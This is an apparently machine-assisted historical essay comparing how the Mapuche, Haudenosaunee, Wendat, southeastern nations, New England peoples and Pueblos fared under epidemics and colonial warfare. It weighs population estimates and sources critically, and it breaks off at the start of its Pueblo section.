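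After this victory the chiefs met to choose a toqui, or war leader, for a wider campaign. Candidates took turns holding up a heavy log, and Caupolicán won. Two other Spanish sources support this story, which readers might otherwise doubt because it is famous from an epic poem by Alonso de Ercilla. The chronicler Jerónimo de Vivar gives much the same account, and Juan de Herrera described the log test as the usual way of choosing a captain.

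A toqui, or war leader, had to persuade many independent groups to fight together. At the assembly before a war, he killed an animal, smeared its heart on the arrows and gave every warrior a piece of the meat. Eating it and then failing to join the army was shameful. Commanders could still withdraw their men, as Lientur did in 1631 when he took 2,000 of an army of 7,000 home just before a battle. He had quarrelled with the other two commanders and seen bad omens.

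The Mapuche also learned to choose ground where horses were of little use. In February 1554 they caught Governor Francisco de Villagra and 160 soldiers coming down the hill of Marigüeño, between wooded ravines and cliffs above the sea. Some Mapuche fighters pulled riders from their saddles using long poles with nooses of tough vine. Others rushed and captured the Spanish cannon. About ninety Spaniards died, and the survivors soon abandoned Concepción.

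### Did disease save Santiago?

Lautaro was now in a position to attack the rest of the colony, and according to some accounts, smallpox stopped him from taking Santiago. Typhus is more likely, since he died in 1557 and the smallpox outbreak came in the following decade. It is still plausible that an epidemic weakened his campaign.

Lautaro had about 8,000 men at Marigüeño. When he marched north two years later, after the epidemic and famine, he could draw few soldiers from the main Mapuche army and had to recruit on the way. In April 1557 he had some 700 Mapuche and 500 allies in his camp on the Mataquito River, about halfway to Santiago. Francisco de Villagra attacked at dawn with 120 Spaniards and a force of Indigenous auxiliaries. Lautaro died in the fighting, and no Mapuche army threatened Santiago on that scale again.

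Lautaro faced other difficulties besides disease. Many warriors had to stay in the south because the Spaniards still held cities there. He also punished northern communities that refused to join him, and their refugees went to Santiago for protection. Even before the epidemic, he had found it hard to follow up his victories because the Mapuche celebrated for weeks after a battle and most of the army then went home.

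Despite the epidemic, Lautaro still had about 4,000 men in 1555 and destroyed Concepción a second time. If the Mapuche had been healthy, they might have taken Santiago and perhaps ended the colony. Spain also failed to finish its conquest after the epidemic. A new governor, García Hurtado de Mendoza, executed Caupolicán and rebuilt the lost cities, but the Mapuche kept attacking them for the next forty years.

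### Horses, iron and hunger

By the early seventeenth century, Mapuche raiders could field 2,000 or 3,000 horses. They stole many of them at night by crawling into Spanish camps where the animals grazed. Mapuche horses carried about 46 kilograms, less than half the usual Spanish load, and could cross marshes where Spanish horses sank to their girths. The judge Hernando Machado complained in 1621 that the colony had enough horses for no more than 200 men.

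Spanish officers disagreed about how good this cavalry was. Governor Alonso de Ribera dismissed the horses as thin and unshod, and said their owners ate them when they were hungry. The soldier Alonso González de Nájera thought most of the men still rode poorly. By the middle of the century, the Jesuit Diego de Rosales described riders who held the reins in their teeth and used both hands for the lance. They had probably improved with another thirty years or so of practice.

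The Mapuche adopted iron just as selectively. They fixed Spanish sword blades to their lances and set horseshoe nails in their clubs. They used captured axes to cut down palisades or block roads with trees. Deserters from the Spanish army made lance heads and horse bits for them at forges in Mapuche territory. The Mapuche had little gunpowder and left most captured guns to the deserters, but they learned to drop to the ground when the Spaniards fired and close in before they could reload. They did this at Palo Seco in 1606 and killed more than a hundred Spaniards.

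Each side tried to starve the other. Spanish columns burned crops every summer, and the Mapuche responded by planting small plots in remote valleys. They grew more wheat, which ripened sooner than maize, and raised more livestock, which they could drive into the mountains. At night they rode their horses through the fields that fed Spanish garrisons. Zapater calls this "antagonistic acculturation," meaning that the Mapuche adopted the enemy's tools to keep their own way of life. They continued to reject Christianity and to live in scattered communities under their own chiefs.

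### Curalaba and the seven cities

In December 1598 Governor Martín García Óñez de Loyola camped at Curalaba on his way to the city of Angol. His men turned their horses loose to graze and went to sleep without posting a sentry. González de Nájera, who reached Chile three years later, wrote that more than forty captains were with the governor. About 150 men from Purén, who were out to rob supply convoys, found the camp by chance and discussed whether to attack. Then they spread out among the tents and killed almost everyone, including Loyola, who died standing with his chain mail in his hands.

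The usual modern figures are larger, at fifty Spaniards and 300 Indigenous auxiliaries against 600 warriors under Pelantaru. The attackers may also have been following the governor. The battle was small by any of these counts, but the Mapuche had now killed two Spanish governors, and a general uprising began within weeks.

Over the next six years they and their southern neighbours, the Huilliche, destroyed seven Spanish cities or forced the inhabitants to leave. These were Angol, Imperial, Villarrica, Valdivia, Osorno, Santa Cruz de Óñez and, on the usual list, Arauco. Spain lost more than half its settlements in Chile. Concepción and Chillán held out north of the Biobío, as did the archipelago of Chiloé in the far south. The cities had depended on Indigenous allies, who either changed sides or were killed by the rebels.

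In a letter to the governor in October 1600, Gregorio Serrano put the losses of the revolt's first two years at 700 soldiers killed, 300 women and children captured, and half a million head of livestock and more than 10,000 horses lost. González de Nájera later put the Spanish dead at over 3,000, a total that may include civilians and deaths from later in the revolt.

The captives and their children joined Mapuche society. Captors forbade them to speak Spanish to each other, and mixed-ancestry children had the same standing as others. Several became war leaders. Zapater thinks there were only 250 to 300 captives in the early seventeenth century, too few to replace much of the population the Mapuche had lost.

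### A standing army paid for by Peru

Until the uprising, colonists who held encomiendas had done much of the fighting at their own expense. In about 1604 Spain set up a permanent army in Chile, the only one it had in the Americas at the time. In 1600 the Crown had assigned 82,500 pesos a year to the war for three years. By 1606 it was assigning 293,000 a year, and it kept to that sum until the end of the century. The money came from the treasury in Lima, which would have paid more than 27 million pesos from 1606 to 1700 if it had paid in full every year.

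Spain's army in Chile had 1,500 places in 1621. Many recruits were poor men of mixed ancestry from Peru, some of them convicts, and their officers despised them. They received part of their pay in goods rather than cash. Some soldiers deserted and gave the Mapuche information and skills. The most successful deserter was Alejo, a soldier of mixed Spanish and Indigenous ancestry who changed sides when his superiors refused to make him an officer. He became one of the main Mapuche commanders after 1655.

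Hernando Machado wanted the Crown to give up the war. He proposed moving the frontier north to the Maule River, evacuating everyone south of it and cutting the army to 500 men. This would have saved 190,000 ducats and left a gap of sixty or seventy leagues between the colony and the Mapuche. The Crown rejected the plan.

Spain stayed partly out of pride, but also because officials feared that the Dutch would settle on the coast as allies of the Mapuche. Dutch privateers had taken the town of Castro on Chiloé in 1600 with Huilliche help, and in 1643 a Dutch fleet arrived to occupy the ruins of Valdivia. Spain fortified the port soon afterwards but held little of the country around it.

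The Spanish army could win battles without gaining territory. At Albarrada in January 1631, Governor Francisco Laso de la Vega had 800 Spaniards and 700 Indigenous allies. The allies had secretly agreed to join whichever side was winning, and he had moved their families into Spanish barracks to keep them loyal. About 5,000 Mapuche attacked, and 1,400 of them died. Ten years later, Spain was negotiating with the Mapuche over the same frontier.

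The Mapuche seem to have used both guerrilla warfare and massed battles throughout the conflict. This contradicts the common view, which Disi Pavlic shares, that they succeeded by giup up massed battles for guerrilla warfare. They ambushed Villagra at Marigüeño in 1554 and fought a pitched battle with thousands of men at Albarrada almost eighty years later. Zapater even sees a shift the other way, from the ambushes of the first revolt to the larger battles of the seventeenth century. Raids and ambushes served the Mapuche better, but they never gave up hope of a single victory that would drive the Spaniards out of Chile.

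### Defensive war and slave raids

The Jesuit Luis de Valdivia, no relation of the conquistador, persuaded Philip III that from 1612 the army should hold the line of the Biobío and stop attacking the free Mapuche, while missionaries tried to convert them peacefully. The king pardoned the rebels and admitted that abuse and forced labour had given them cause to revolt. He promised never to grant them in encomienda again, and asked them to warn his governor when foreign ships appeared.

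The policy had trouble from the start. In December 1612 the Mapuche leader Anganamón had three Jesuits killed in a dispute over his wives, because the missionaries opposed polygamy. Both sides kept raiding, and in the mid-1620s the Crown went back to offensive war.

Many soldiers and officials preferred that the war continue, because they made money by selling prisoners as slaves. Enslaving Indigenous people was generally illegal in the Spanish empire, but in 1608 the Crown allowed it for Mapuche captured in war. Melchor Calderón, a churchman in Santiago, had argued in 1599 that the prospect of slaves would attract volunteers and end the war sooner. Instead, legal enslavement gave the army a reason to prolong it.

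In 1634 the Crown's lawyer in Santiago, Pedro Machado de Chávez, described how the slave trade worked. Officers certified six-year-olds as over ten and a half, the legal age for enslaving them. Soldiers kidnapped children from peaceful communities and obtained papers falsely identifying them as prisoners of war. Ships carried the captives to Lima, where most soon died. He accused Governor Laso de la Vega of having a stake in the trade. The officer Jerónimo de Quiroga later wrote that under some governors the army had seized 5,000 people, worth a million and a half, which was about five times the army's yearly subsidy if he meant pesos.

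Slave raiding must have reduced the Mapuche population, but it also gave people who might have accepted Spanish rule a strong reason to resist. Lientur, for example, was a Spanish ally who changed sides because officers demanded labour from his people and one officer refused to return his enslaved relative.

### From Quillín to the peace of the frontier

Mapuche leaders and Spanish officials had been holding parlamentos since the early 1600s. At Paicaví in 1605, the communities of Arauco and Tucapel agreed to become vassals of the king, provided they paid only a moderate tribute and did no labour for private colonists. This made them Spain's allies against other Mapuche, including those of Purén.

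The Marquis of Baides, then governor, met a much wider group of leaders at Quillín in 1641. He told them that the king wanted their conversion rather than their gold or their families. The two sides buried weapons and planted over them a branch of canelo, a tree sacred to the Mapuche. The Mapuche released some captives, and the people of Arauco and Purén made peace with each other. The toqui Butapichón said frankly that warriors would be giving up the fame and plunder they won in war.

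What the Spanish recognized at Quillín is open to dispute. Disi Pavlic says that they acknowledged the Mapuche as an independent state. The agreements also referred to obedience to the king, but Quiroga joked that the Mapuche gave their obedience merely by saying so. He found their promises to listen to preachers and fight Spain's enemies just as empty. Each side could keep its own view of who ruled the land, but in practice the Mapuche still ruled it.

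Further parlamentos followed in 1647 and 1651, but the slave raids went on. In 1653 Captain Luis Ponce used Mapuche allies to attack the Cunco, a people in the south, and 1,500 of the allies died. Quiroga thought this kind of service drove Spain's allies to join the general uprising of 1655, because they had decided that they were losing more lives as friends of the Spaniards than they would as enemies.

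The rebels destroyed estates throughout the south. Quiroga judged the damage worse than in 1598 because the colony had more to lose. Messengers carried a bloodstained arrow, the traditional summons to war, as far as the districts north of Santiago. The Spaniards lost more than 500 men in three years.

In 1662 the Crown pardoned the rebels and banned raids into their territory unless a war council approved them. It also ordered that soldiers be paid in cash so they would have less need to plunder. A royal order of 1674 banned all enslavement of Indigenous people in Chile, though the practice took years to end. Zapater, following Villalobos, regards 1662 as the year Spain gave up the conquest and accepted Mapuche autonomy. The historian Guillaume Boccara objects to calling what followed peace, because he thinks Spain was still trying to control the Mapuche through missions and treaties.

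### Trade and the Pampas

After 1662 raids continued, but parlamentos became a regular way of managing the border. Officials gave presents to the chiefs and paid some of them to protect travelling merchants. Fourteen leaders, including women, eventually received official stipends. Spain was now paying both the Mapuche to keep the peace and an army to guard against them. Early in the eighteenth century, it cut the army's subsidy to 100,000 pesos.

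The Mapuche traded livestock to the colonists for alcohol and manufactured goods. Much of the livestock came from the Pampas, the grasslands east of the Andes in what is now Argentina. Mapuche groups had been moving there through the mountain passes, trading with the local peoples, fighting some of them and spreading their own language and customs. By the early nineteenth century they controlled much of the region's trade in salt and cattle, and raided as far as Córdoba and Buenos Aires.

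This expansion gave the Mapuche pasture and trade that Spain could not reach from Chile, and a refuge if a war went badly. It also depended on the colonies, since colonists owned many of the cattle the Mapuche captured and bought many of those they sold. The profits helped a few leaders gain land and followers at their rivals' expense.

Those rivalries divided the Mapuche when Chile fought for independence. Most groups sided with Spain, partly because they had sworn alliances at the parlamentos. Venancio Coñoepán fought for the new republic, while Francisco Mariluán kept fighting for the royalists after Spain's defeat at Maipú in 1818. In January 1825 Mariluán made his own peace with Chile at Tapihue. Spain lost Chile without regaining the Araucanía, which remained independent until the Chilean campaigns of 1861 to 1883.

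### The Mapuche-speaking peoples whom Spain subdued

Not everyone who spoke Mapudungun, the Mapuche language, stayed free. The table uses Villalobos's population estimates, as Zapater reports them.

| People | Homeland | Population before the conquest | Relations with Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picunche | Choapa River to Maule River | 145,000 | Under Spanish rule by 1550 |
| Mapuche of the centre | Itata River to Toltén River | 450,000 | Free south of the Biobío after 1598–1604 |
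| Mainland Huilliche | Toltén River to Bueno River | 120,000 | Free after 1598–1604; Spain later returned to Valdivia and Osorno |
| Huilliche of Chiloé | Chiloé archipelago | about 30,000 | Under Spanish rule from 1567 |

Disi Pavlic suggests that the Picunche were easier to conquer because they were more settled and had already lived under the Incas. This can only be part of the answer. In September 1541 the Picunche leader Michimalonco burned Santiago, and his people then left their fields unplanted for years to try to starve the Spaniards out. The southern Picunche lived beyond the usual limits of Inca control, yet Spain subdued them too.

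The Picunche's smaller numbers probably mattered more. There were about a third as many Picunche as Mapuche in the centre, and they lived around the main Spanish settlement. Once they were under Spanish rule, the colonists used them as labourers and porters for the southern war, and settled prisoners from other regions among them. By the seventeenth century the Picunche were losing their language and separate identity. The same could happen much closer to the free territory. Bengoa thinks the Mapuche just north of the Biobío never recovered from labour in the gold mines.

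Spain held Chiloé more easily because it could send ships there. After the Huilliche helped the Dutch in 1600, a Spanish force burned eighteen chiefs alive in a hut, and its commander ordered thirty more hanged. The islanders did not rebel again for a long time. In the Araucanía, Spanish cruelty on a similar scale provoked more rebellion, perhaps because survivors could escape into country that no garrison controlled.

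Historians have offered several explanations for why the people of the Araucanía did better. Boccara emphasizes their readiness to absorb foreign people and methods. Disi Pavlic thinks cultural distance prevented the Spaniards from telling enemies from potential friends, especially once the army got its supplies from Peru and no longer had to deal with local people for food. But the slavers who forged papers for kidnapped allies knew their victims were friendly, so greed explains their behaviour better than ignorance does.

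Francis Goicovich points to alliances among the Mapuche. Groups of about nine levos, called ayllarehues, were working together by the end of the sixteenth century, and larger alliances called butalmapu appeared soon afterwards. That timing fits the loss of the seven cities well. The Picunche faced Valdivia in the 1540s, before these alliances existed, while the Mapuche further south had almost fifty years of war to build them.

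## How did nations of eastern North America keep their power after the epidemics?

The Haudenosaunee formed their league before any Europeans settled near them, whereas the Mapuche formed their largest alliances while already fighting Spain. The league's five nations were, from east to west, the Mohawks, Oneidas, Onondagas, Cayugas and Senecas. They had often fought one another until they formed the league, around the early 1500s according to the reference publisher EBSCO. A council of fifty chiefs settled disputes among them.

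Smallpox struck the eastern villages of the Haudenosaunee league in 1634. That December Harmen Meyndertsz van den Bogaert walked west from Fort Orange, a Dutch trading post where Albany now stands, to find out why fewer furs were coming in. He learned that one Mohawk leader, Adriochten, was living apart from his village in a small cabin because of the disease. At Canagere, the central Mohawk village, he saw "nothing but graves". Yet by 1660 the league had broken up four neighbouring nations or confederacies.

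### Counting the Mohawks

*Iroquoia* (2025), a Cornell University Press history of Haudenosaunee life, estimates that the Mohawk population fell 63 per cent, from 7,740 before the epidemic to 2,835 after it.

The estimate comes from the remains of their villages. Van den Bogaert counted 180 longhouses, the bark-covered houses that several related families shared, in eight Mohawk villages. William Starna calculated the population by assuming that all 180 were full. Archaeologists later found that the Mohawks had lived in some of these villages one after another, leaving half-empty houses behind when the survivors moved to smaller places. To work out which villages were occupied at the same time, the archaeologist Dean Snow planned to radiocarbon-date maize from 48 Mohawk sites and place each site within a decade. The size of most villages was already known, so good dates would let him estimate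 how many people lived in the valley at one time.

A figure like 7,740 is less exact than it looks, because it depends on how many people lived in each house. But a separate count fits the lower number. Isaac Jogues, a Jesuit whom the Mohawks held captive in 1642 and 1643, reported 700 or 800 fighting men. At four or five people to each fighting man, there would have been 2,800 to 4,000 Mohawks.

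EBSCO's *Native American Smallpox Epidemics in the 17th Century* gives a higher death rate, with nearly 80 per cent of 8,100 Mohawks dying within two years. That would leave about 1,600 people, and the fighting men Jogues reported would be almost half of them. The article's figures for the Five Nations, a fall from 160,000 people to 20,000 by 1641, are much harder to believe. The Mohawks and Oneidas together had at most about 12,000 people before the epidemic, so the other three nations would have needed nearly 150,000 to reach 160,000.

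For the Oneidas, *Iroquoia* estimates a fall from 3,700–4,200 people to 1,500–1,800. It gives the death rate as just over 40 per cent, but by its own figures that is roughly the share who survived, and the loss was nearer 60 per cent. The Onondagas seem to have escaped at first. Eric Jones (2010), in *Population History of the Onondaga and Oneida Iroquois, A.D. 1500–1700*, estimated their population from the area of their settlements and found that it grew until the middle of the seventeenth century, then fell sharply. This is a good reason not to apply the Mohawk death rate to the whole league.

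European diseases had probably not reduced the Mohawk population before these losses. Snow (1996), in *Mohawk Demography and the Effects of Exogenous Epidemics on American Indian Populations*, concluded that the diseases did not reach the Northeast before the seventeenth century. After 1634, the Five Nations had further epidemics of varying severity in 1637, 1639, 1649, 1669, 1678–79, 1681, 1687–91 and 1696. Snow estimated that in the 1670s the Mohawks had 86 longhouses with about 23 people in each, or almost 2,000 people.

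### Replacing the dead

When a Haudenosaunee person died, neighbours gave the family wampum, strings or belts of shell beads, to ease its grief. If the gifts did not ease it, the women of the household could demand a raid for captives. Village leaders shared out the prisoners among grieving families, and the elder women of each family decided whether to adopt them or have them killed. The historian Daniel Richter describes these steps in a passage that the National Humanities Center reproduces. Such mourning wars were an old custom, and the epidemics left the Haudenosaunee with far more dead to replace.

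An adopted captive took over the duties and privileges of a dead person. Raiders preferred women and children from peoples whose customs resembled their own, because these captives settled in more easily. Captured fighters were more likely to die in a ritual execution. Adoption could restore a village much faster than births, since an adult captive could farm or bear children straight away.

The villages took in many outsiders. In 1657 Jesuit missionaries reported people from seven nations living among the Onondagas and from eleven among the Senecas. In 1668 the missionary Jacques Bruyas wrote that Algonquian and Wendat captives made up two-thirds of the main Oneida village. He may have exaggerated, because captives were the people most interested in his mission, but even half would be a large share.

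Not all of them became Haudenosaunee in the way their captors intended. Some Wendat groups lived in their own villages nearby and remained Catholic. Missionaries encouraged converts to move to settlements along the St Lawrence River, and in the 1670s many Wendat families left, followed by Mohawk relatives and neighbours. By 1673 the Jesuits claimed that more Mohawks lived in New France than in the Mohawk Valley. Snow's count of almost 2,000 people in the valley makes this doubtful, but the loss was serious. In 1700 a New York official estimated that nearly two-thirds of Mohawks lived in Canada.

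Mourning wars also killed Haudenosaunee fighters and spread disease. *Iroquoia* suggests that the epidemic of 1634 started along the St Lawrence and that raiders could have brought it home with sick Wendat prisoners.

### Beaver for guns

When Van den Bogaert visited in 1634, Mohawks and Oneidas followed him around, shouting at him to fire his gun. Within ten years they had many of their own. Jogues counted 300 guns among the Mohawks, enough for about two in five fighting men, and said they used them skillfully. When the Dutch trader Arent van Curler visited in 1642 to seek Jogues's release, he had to wait 15 minutes outside each village while the residents fired salutes.

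The Mohawks bought these guns with beaver skins. A firelock, the better kind of gun, cost a Dutch trader about twelve guilders, and he could sell it for as much as 120 guilders, or about twenty pelts. Van den Bogaert's guide had caught 120 beavers, enough to buy six firelocks at that price. Dutch officials banned the sale of guns to Indigenous people in 1639 and again in 1641, which suggests that traders had ignored the first ban. Jogues and Van Curler both saw the guns, and archaeologists have found firearms at three Mohawk sites of the early 1640s. This evidence counts against the historian Brian Given's doubt that the Haudenosaunee had access to firearms before 1648.

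The Haudenosaunee could not make guns or powder and relied on Europeans for repairs. When England took over the Dutch colony and renamed it New York, the Haudenosaunee negotiated a set of alliances known as the Covenant Chain, which kept goods coming from Albany. A Jotwell review of Pekka Hämäläinen's *Indigenous Continent* quotes his view that they also made peace with New France, partly because the battered colony could still provide arms.

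### A league without a commander

The league did not give the Five Nations a common army or a single foreign policy. Each nation could fight its own wars, and village leaders often undermined one another to win European trade. The University of Scranton distinguishes the old league, a cultural institution that bound the nations together, from the confederacy that developed later to deal with European empires.

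The main military value of the Haudenosaunee League was that none of its five nations had to guard against the other four. The League also made it risky to attack any one of them. When a French governor marched against the Senecas in 1684 and expected the other nations to stand aside, the Jesuit Jean de Lamberville told him that he could not attack one village without fighting them all. Under a custom called the Dish with One Spoon, communities fed neighbours who had lost their homes or harvests, so burning a nation's maize did not necessarily starve it.

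Adoption, guns and the league strengthened one another. Guns helped raiders take captives, adopting captives kept up the number of hunters and farmers, and hunting paid for more guns. The league kept peace among the Five Nations, so most of the violence fell on other people.

### The destruction of the Wendat

The Wendat, whom the French called Hurons, suffered most. They were a confederacy of farming nations south of Georgian Bay, in what is now Ontario. They lived in longhouses and spoke a language related to those of the Haudenosaunee. EBSCO puts their population at 20,000 to 35,000 before the epidemics of 1634 to 1640. Most estimates suggest that at least half died.

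In 1634, after sickness and a large Haudenosaunee attack, Wendat traders on the St Lawrence asked to take home well-armed Frenchmen instead of Jesuits, who carried no guns. The French sent the missionaries anyway and generally sold guns only to converts. The Wendat were soon short of weapons and divided over Christianity.

In July 1648 the Haudenosaunee destroyed a large Wendat town. On 16 March 1649 about a thousand Mohawks and Senecas, who had spent the winter in the region, took two more within hours. The remaining Wendat burned their own villages and left. Many starved the next winter on Gahoendoe, an island in Georgian Bay. A few hundred moved near Québec, others fled west, and many joined the Haudenosaunee, as captives or because they had nowhere safer to go. The Petun, Neutral and Erie nations broke up over the next few years.

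The Haudenosaunee fought for both furs and captives. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Iroquois Wars* traces these conflicts to competition in the fur trade, but raiders who wanted only furs had little reason to bring home hundreds of women and children.

The Wendat defeat is the best evidence in the region that epidemics did not decide who kept power, because two similar confederacies had the same diseases in the same years and one destroyed the other. It also complicates Hämäläinen's argument that small, decentralised, kinship-based polities were poor targets for invaders. The Wendat had no king to capture, and this structure might have frustrated a Spanish governor who wanted tribute, but it gave little protection against neighbours who wanted captives.

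Adoption also did not undo the losses for the region as a whole, because it moved survivors from one people to another, and the fighting that came with it killed many more.

### Burned villages

Hämäläinen considers the Five Nations of the Haudenosaunee the strongest power in seventeenth-century North America. *Power of the Peoples*, in The American Scholar, summarizes his account that they dominated the country from Lake Erie to the Connecticut River at their height around 1680. Historians dispute whether "empire" suits Indigenous nations with this kind of power. The Haudenosaunee also lost battles. In 1663 the Susquehannocks, who had their own European suppliers, drove off a Haudenosaunee army of 800. Truces with the French in 1667 and with the northern and eastern Algonquins in 1672, listed in the Canadian online textbook OpenTextBC, helped the Haudenosaunee continue that war.

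New France invaded five times in thirty years.

| Year | Approximate force | Main target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1666 | 1,400 | Mohawks | The French burned five empty villages |
| 1684 | Nearly 1,000 French and several hundred allies | Senecas | Sickness and hunger forced a retreat |
| 1687 | Over 2,000 | Senecas | The French destroyed four towns and their crops |
| 1693 | 625 | Mohawks | The French burned three villages and took nearly 300 captives, most of whom escaped |
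| 1696 | Nearly 2,200 | Onondagas and Oneidas | The Onondagas burned their own town and left; the French destroyed their crops and the Oneida town |

The commanders measured success by how much maize they destroyed. In 1687 the Marquis de Denonville claimed to have destroyed 1.2 million bushels, which cannot be right. A visitor in 1677 counted 324 Seneca houses. If each held as many people as Snow's Mohawk longhouses, there were about 7,500 Senecas, and Denonville would have destroyed 160 bushels per person. His western allies refused to help destroy the crops and told him that the other Haudenosaunee nations would feed the Senecas. In 1690 a French officer, Captain Duplessis, complained that not one Seneca had died of hunger.

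Duplessis probably understated the suffering of the Haudenosaunee. Smallpox killed more than 300 of them between 1688 and 1691. In 1693 the Mohawks had to ask New York for food to avoid starvation, and harvests were poor in 1695, 1698 and 1699. Even so, the Haudenosaunee rebuilt their towns each time, and the French went home because they had too few people to occupy the country.

### The settlement of 1701

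By 1700 the Haudenosaunee had strong reasons to change their policy. New York had not protected them from the French, and its 1697 treaty with France had left them at war. More than fifty Onondagas and Senecas died in battles with western nations in the first months of 1700.

Some Haudenosaunee leaders wanted closer ties with the French and others with the English. Teganissorens, an Onondaga, argued for trading with both without giving either military support. Supporters of all three positions eventually worked together, and in the summer of 1701 their delegates concluded one treaty with New France and its Indigenous allies at Montréal and another with the English at Albany. *Iroquoia* calls them the Grand Settlement of 1701. The Haudenosaunee would stay neutral in wars between France and England, hunt safely to the north and west, and trade with both colonies.

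Both empires had reasons to accept Haudenosaunee neutrality. New York relied on the Haudenosaunee for furs and as a barrier against French raids. New France feared that its western allies would take their furs to Albany if they made peace with the Haudenosaunee, and Governor Frontenac had attacked the Onondagas in 1696 partly to prevent such a peace. But neutrality removed a dangerous enemy from France's next war with England. The Haudenosaunee could no longer hold all of their hunting grounds around the Great Lakes by force, so they also asked the English to defend this land, which they measured at 800 miles by 400, against the French.

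France and England both claimed to rule the Haudenosaunee, but their claims had little effect in practice. In 1684 the Onondaga speaker Otreouti answered both claims with "We are born Freemen" and said that his people depended on neither governor. In 1700 New York sent its chief engineer, Wolfgang Römer, to choose a site for a fort near Onondaga, but he went home without one. Oneida men would not build him a canoe, Onondaga guides led him to swamps instead of the lakeshore he wanted to see, and Onondaga leaders told him not to expect an answer before spring.

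The settlement can also be read as a retreat. A New York official who visited in 1700 found the Onondagas "much dejected and in a staggering condition". The end of the western raids also cut off a large source of captives. But the Haudenosaunee gained more than forty years of relative peace with both empires and the western nations. They rebuilt their towns, charged western traders for hospitality on the way to Albany, and in the early 1720s admitted a sixth nation, the Tuscaroras, who had fled wars in Carolina.

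### The end of the balance

Neutrality worked only as long as France and Britain both had colonies nearby. The British conquest of New France in 1760 left the Haudenosaunee with only one imperial supplier, and settlers were moving closer. Their diplomacy still mattered to Britain, which bought a vast area south of the Ohio River from them at Fort Stanwix in 1768. Other nations lived or hunted on much of that land.

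In the American Revolution the Haudenosaunee again had two sides to choose from, but this time they could not agree to stay neutral. Most Mohawks, Onondagas, Cayugas and Senecas eventually fought for Britain, while most Oneidas and Tuscaroras supported the Americans. Disease weakened the league's council just as it faced this split. In January 1777 Oneida messengers reported that an epidemic had killed about ninety people at Onondaga, including three leading chiefs, and that the league's council fire had gone out. That August, Haudenosaunee fought on both sides at the battle of Oriskany.

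In 1779 General John Sullivan led more than 4,000 American soldiers through the western towns. He reported burning forty of them and destroying 160,000 bushels of maize. Thousands of refugees went to the British fort at Niagara for food. The French had fought much the same kind of campaign, with a very different result. New France had only about 15,000 colonists in 1700, but the United States had well over two million people, many of them eager to farm the land that Sullivan's men had just seen. Britain made peace in 1783 without protecting its Haudenosaunee allies, and the United States then dictated the treaty of 1784.

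### Catawbas, Creeks and Cherokees

After 1701 Haudenosaunee raiders turned south against the Catawbas of the Carolina piedmont, a people who had also rebuilt themselves from survivors. Slave raids had helped spread smallpox inland in the Southeast in the 1690s, leaving many small communities unable to defend themselves, and some gathered around the Catawbas. The trader James Adair reported that people in the nation spoke more than twenty dialects in 1743. Absorbing these communities preserved the Catawbas as a people, but the nation remained small and did not become a regional power. Smallpox killed perhaps half of the Catawbas in 1759, and four years later they accepted a reserve fifteen miles square.

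The Creeks were more successful. Towns speaking Muskogee, Hitchiti, Alabama and other languages joined together in what are now Georgia and Alabama. Each town kept its own leaders, and the Creeks took in refugees, including Natchez people whom the French had driven from the lower Mississippi around 1730. Peter Wood, a historian of the colonial South, estimated that the Creeks grew from about 9,000 people in 1700 to 15,000 in 1790. Until 1763 they could also trade with the British, French and Spanish.

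The Cherokees relied less on newcomers and took longer to recover. Adair thought smallpox killed nearly half of them around 1738, and British and American armies burned dozens of their towns between 1760 and 1776. They lost a great deal of land but kept their own government. A census in 1835 counted more than 16,000 Cherokees in the East, three years before the United States expelled most of them.

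### Coastal New England after 1616

Coastal New England is the strongest case in the region for the view that disease opened the land to colonists. An epidemic spread there between 1616 and 1619, just before English families began to arrive. Nobody has identified the disease with certainty. The National Library of Medicine's *AD 1616–19* calls it smallpox, while the New England Historical Society's *Exactly How New England's Indian Population Was Decimated* calls it a plague. The library cites estimates that 70,000 to 90,000 people lived in New England before the epidemic.

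The death toll varied widely from place to place. Almost all the Wampanoags on the coast between Plymouth and Boston died or fled, but the epidemic was far milder south of Plymouth. Along the Merrimack River, it killed three-quarters of the Pennacooks, whom Mohawk raids had already weakened. It also almost wiped out two related groups on the Massachusetts coast.

In 1620 the Plymouth colonists built their town on the site of Patuxet, an empty Wampanoag village with fields already cleared. American Indian magazine points out that they did not consider whether surviving Wampanoags might want to return. The Wampanoag leader Massasoit allied with the colonists by treaty in 1621, when his weakened people were under pressure from the Narragansetts to the west, whom the epidemic had spared. Smallpox struck the region in the early 1630s, as thousands more English settlers were landing. The minister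 Increase Mather later wrote that God had ended a quarrel over land at Saugus by sending smallpox to the Indians there.

Even so, the English were slow to gain control of southern New England. They fought the Pequots in 1637 and a much larger war in 1675 and 1676 against Massasoit's son Metacom, whom they called King Philip. Encouraged by New York's governor, Mohawks attacked Metacom's winter camp. Metacom was defeated sixty years after the epidemic began. Colonists had occupied Patuxet, where almost nobody remained, after only four years, but the southern Wampanoags, who had lost fewer people, stayed independent for two more generations.

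The severity of the epidemic therefore mattered, but it does not fully explain the contrast with the Haudenosaunee. The Pennacooks lost about 75 per cent of their people and the Mohawks 63 per cent, not an enormous difference. But the Mohawks lived far from the sea, had four allied nations behind them, and dealt at first with Dutch traders who needed them to bring in furs. English families in New England wanted the fields, and some 20,000 migrants had arrived by the early 1640s, occupying the land before its people had time to recover. Colonists later began to farm along the Mohawk River too, and by 1700 their advance was already restricting the Mohawks' movement in their own valley.

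## How did the Pueblos, Comanches and Lakotas gain ground while disease spread?

The Pueblos of what is now New Mexico lost most of their towns under Spanish rule and then, in August 1680, drove the Spaniards out. Unlike the Mapuche or the Haudenosaunee, they were regaining lost independence. On the Plains to the east and north, the Comanches and Lakotas grew stronger during the eighteenth century even though smallpox killed many of them. The Lakotas gained partly because the disease killed a larger share of their neighbours.

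### Pueblo losses under Spanish rule

Spaniards first reached the Pueblos in 1539 but did not settle among them until 1598, when Juan de Oñate arrived with 129 soldiers. The following year his men attacked the clifftop town of Acoma, enslaved about 600 people and cut a foot off some of the town's men, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In 1680, Pueblo Natives in the Southwest Launched the First Successful* (2026). Colonists with encomiendas took maize, cloth and labour from the towns, and Franciscan friars made the Pueblos build mission churches.

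Nobody knows how many Pueblo people there were in 1598. Marc Simmons, in *The numerous and fascinating stories of New Mexico pueblos*, offers 60,000 as "a good guess", excluding the Hopis of what is now Arizona. Other estimates are nearer 40,000. An online history text from CNM, a community college in Albuquerque, puts deaths in the smallpox epidemic of 1640 at 3,000, or about a tenth of the Pueblo population. That implies a population of about 30,000 before the outbreak, roughly a quarter less than the lower estimate for 1598 and half the higher one.

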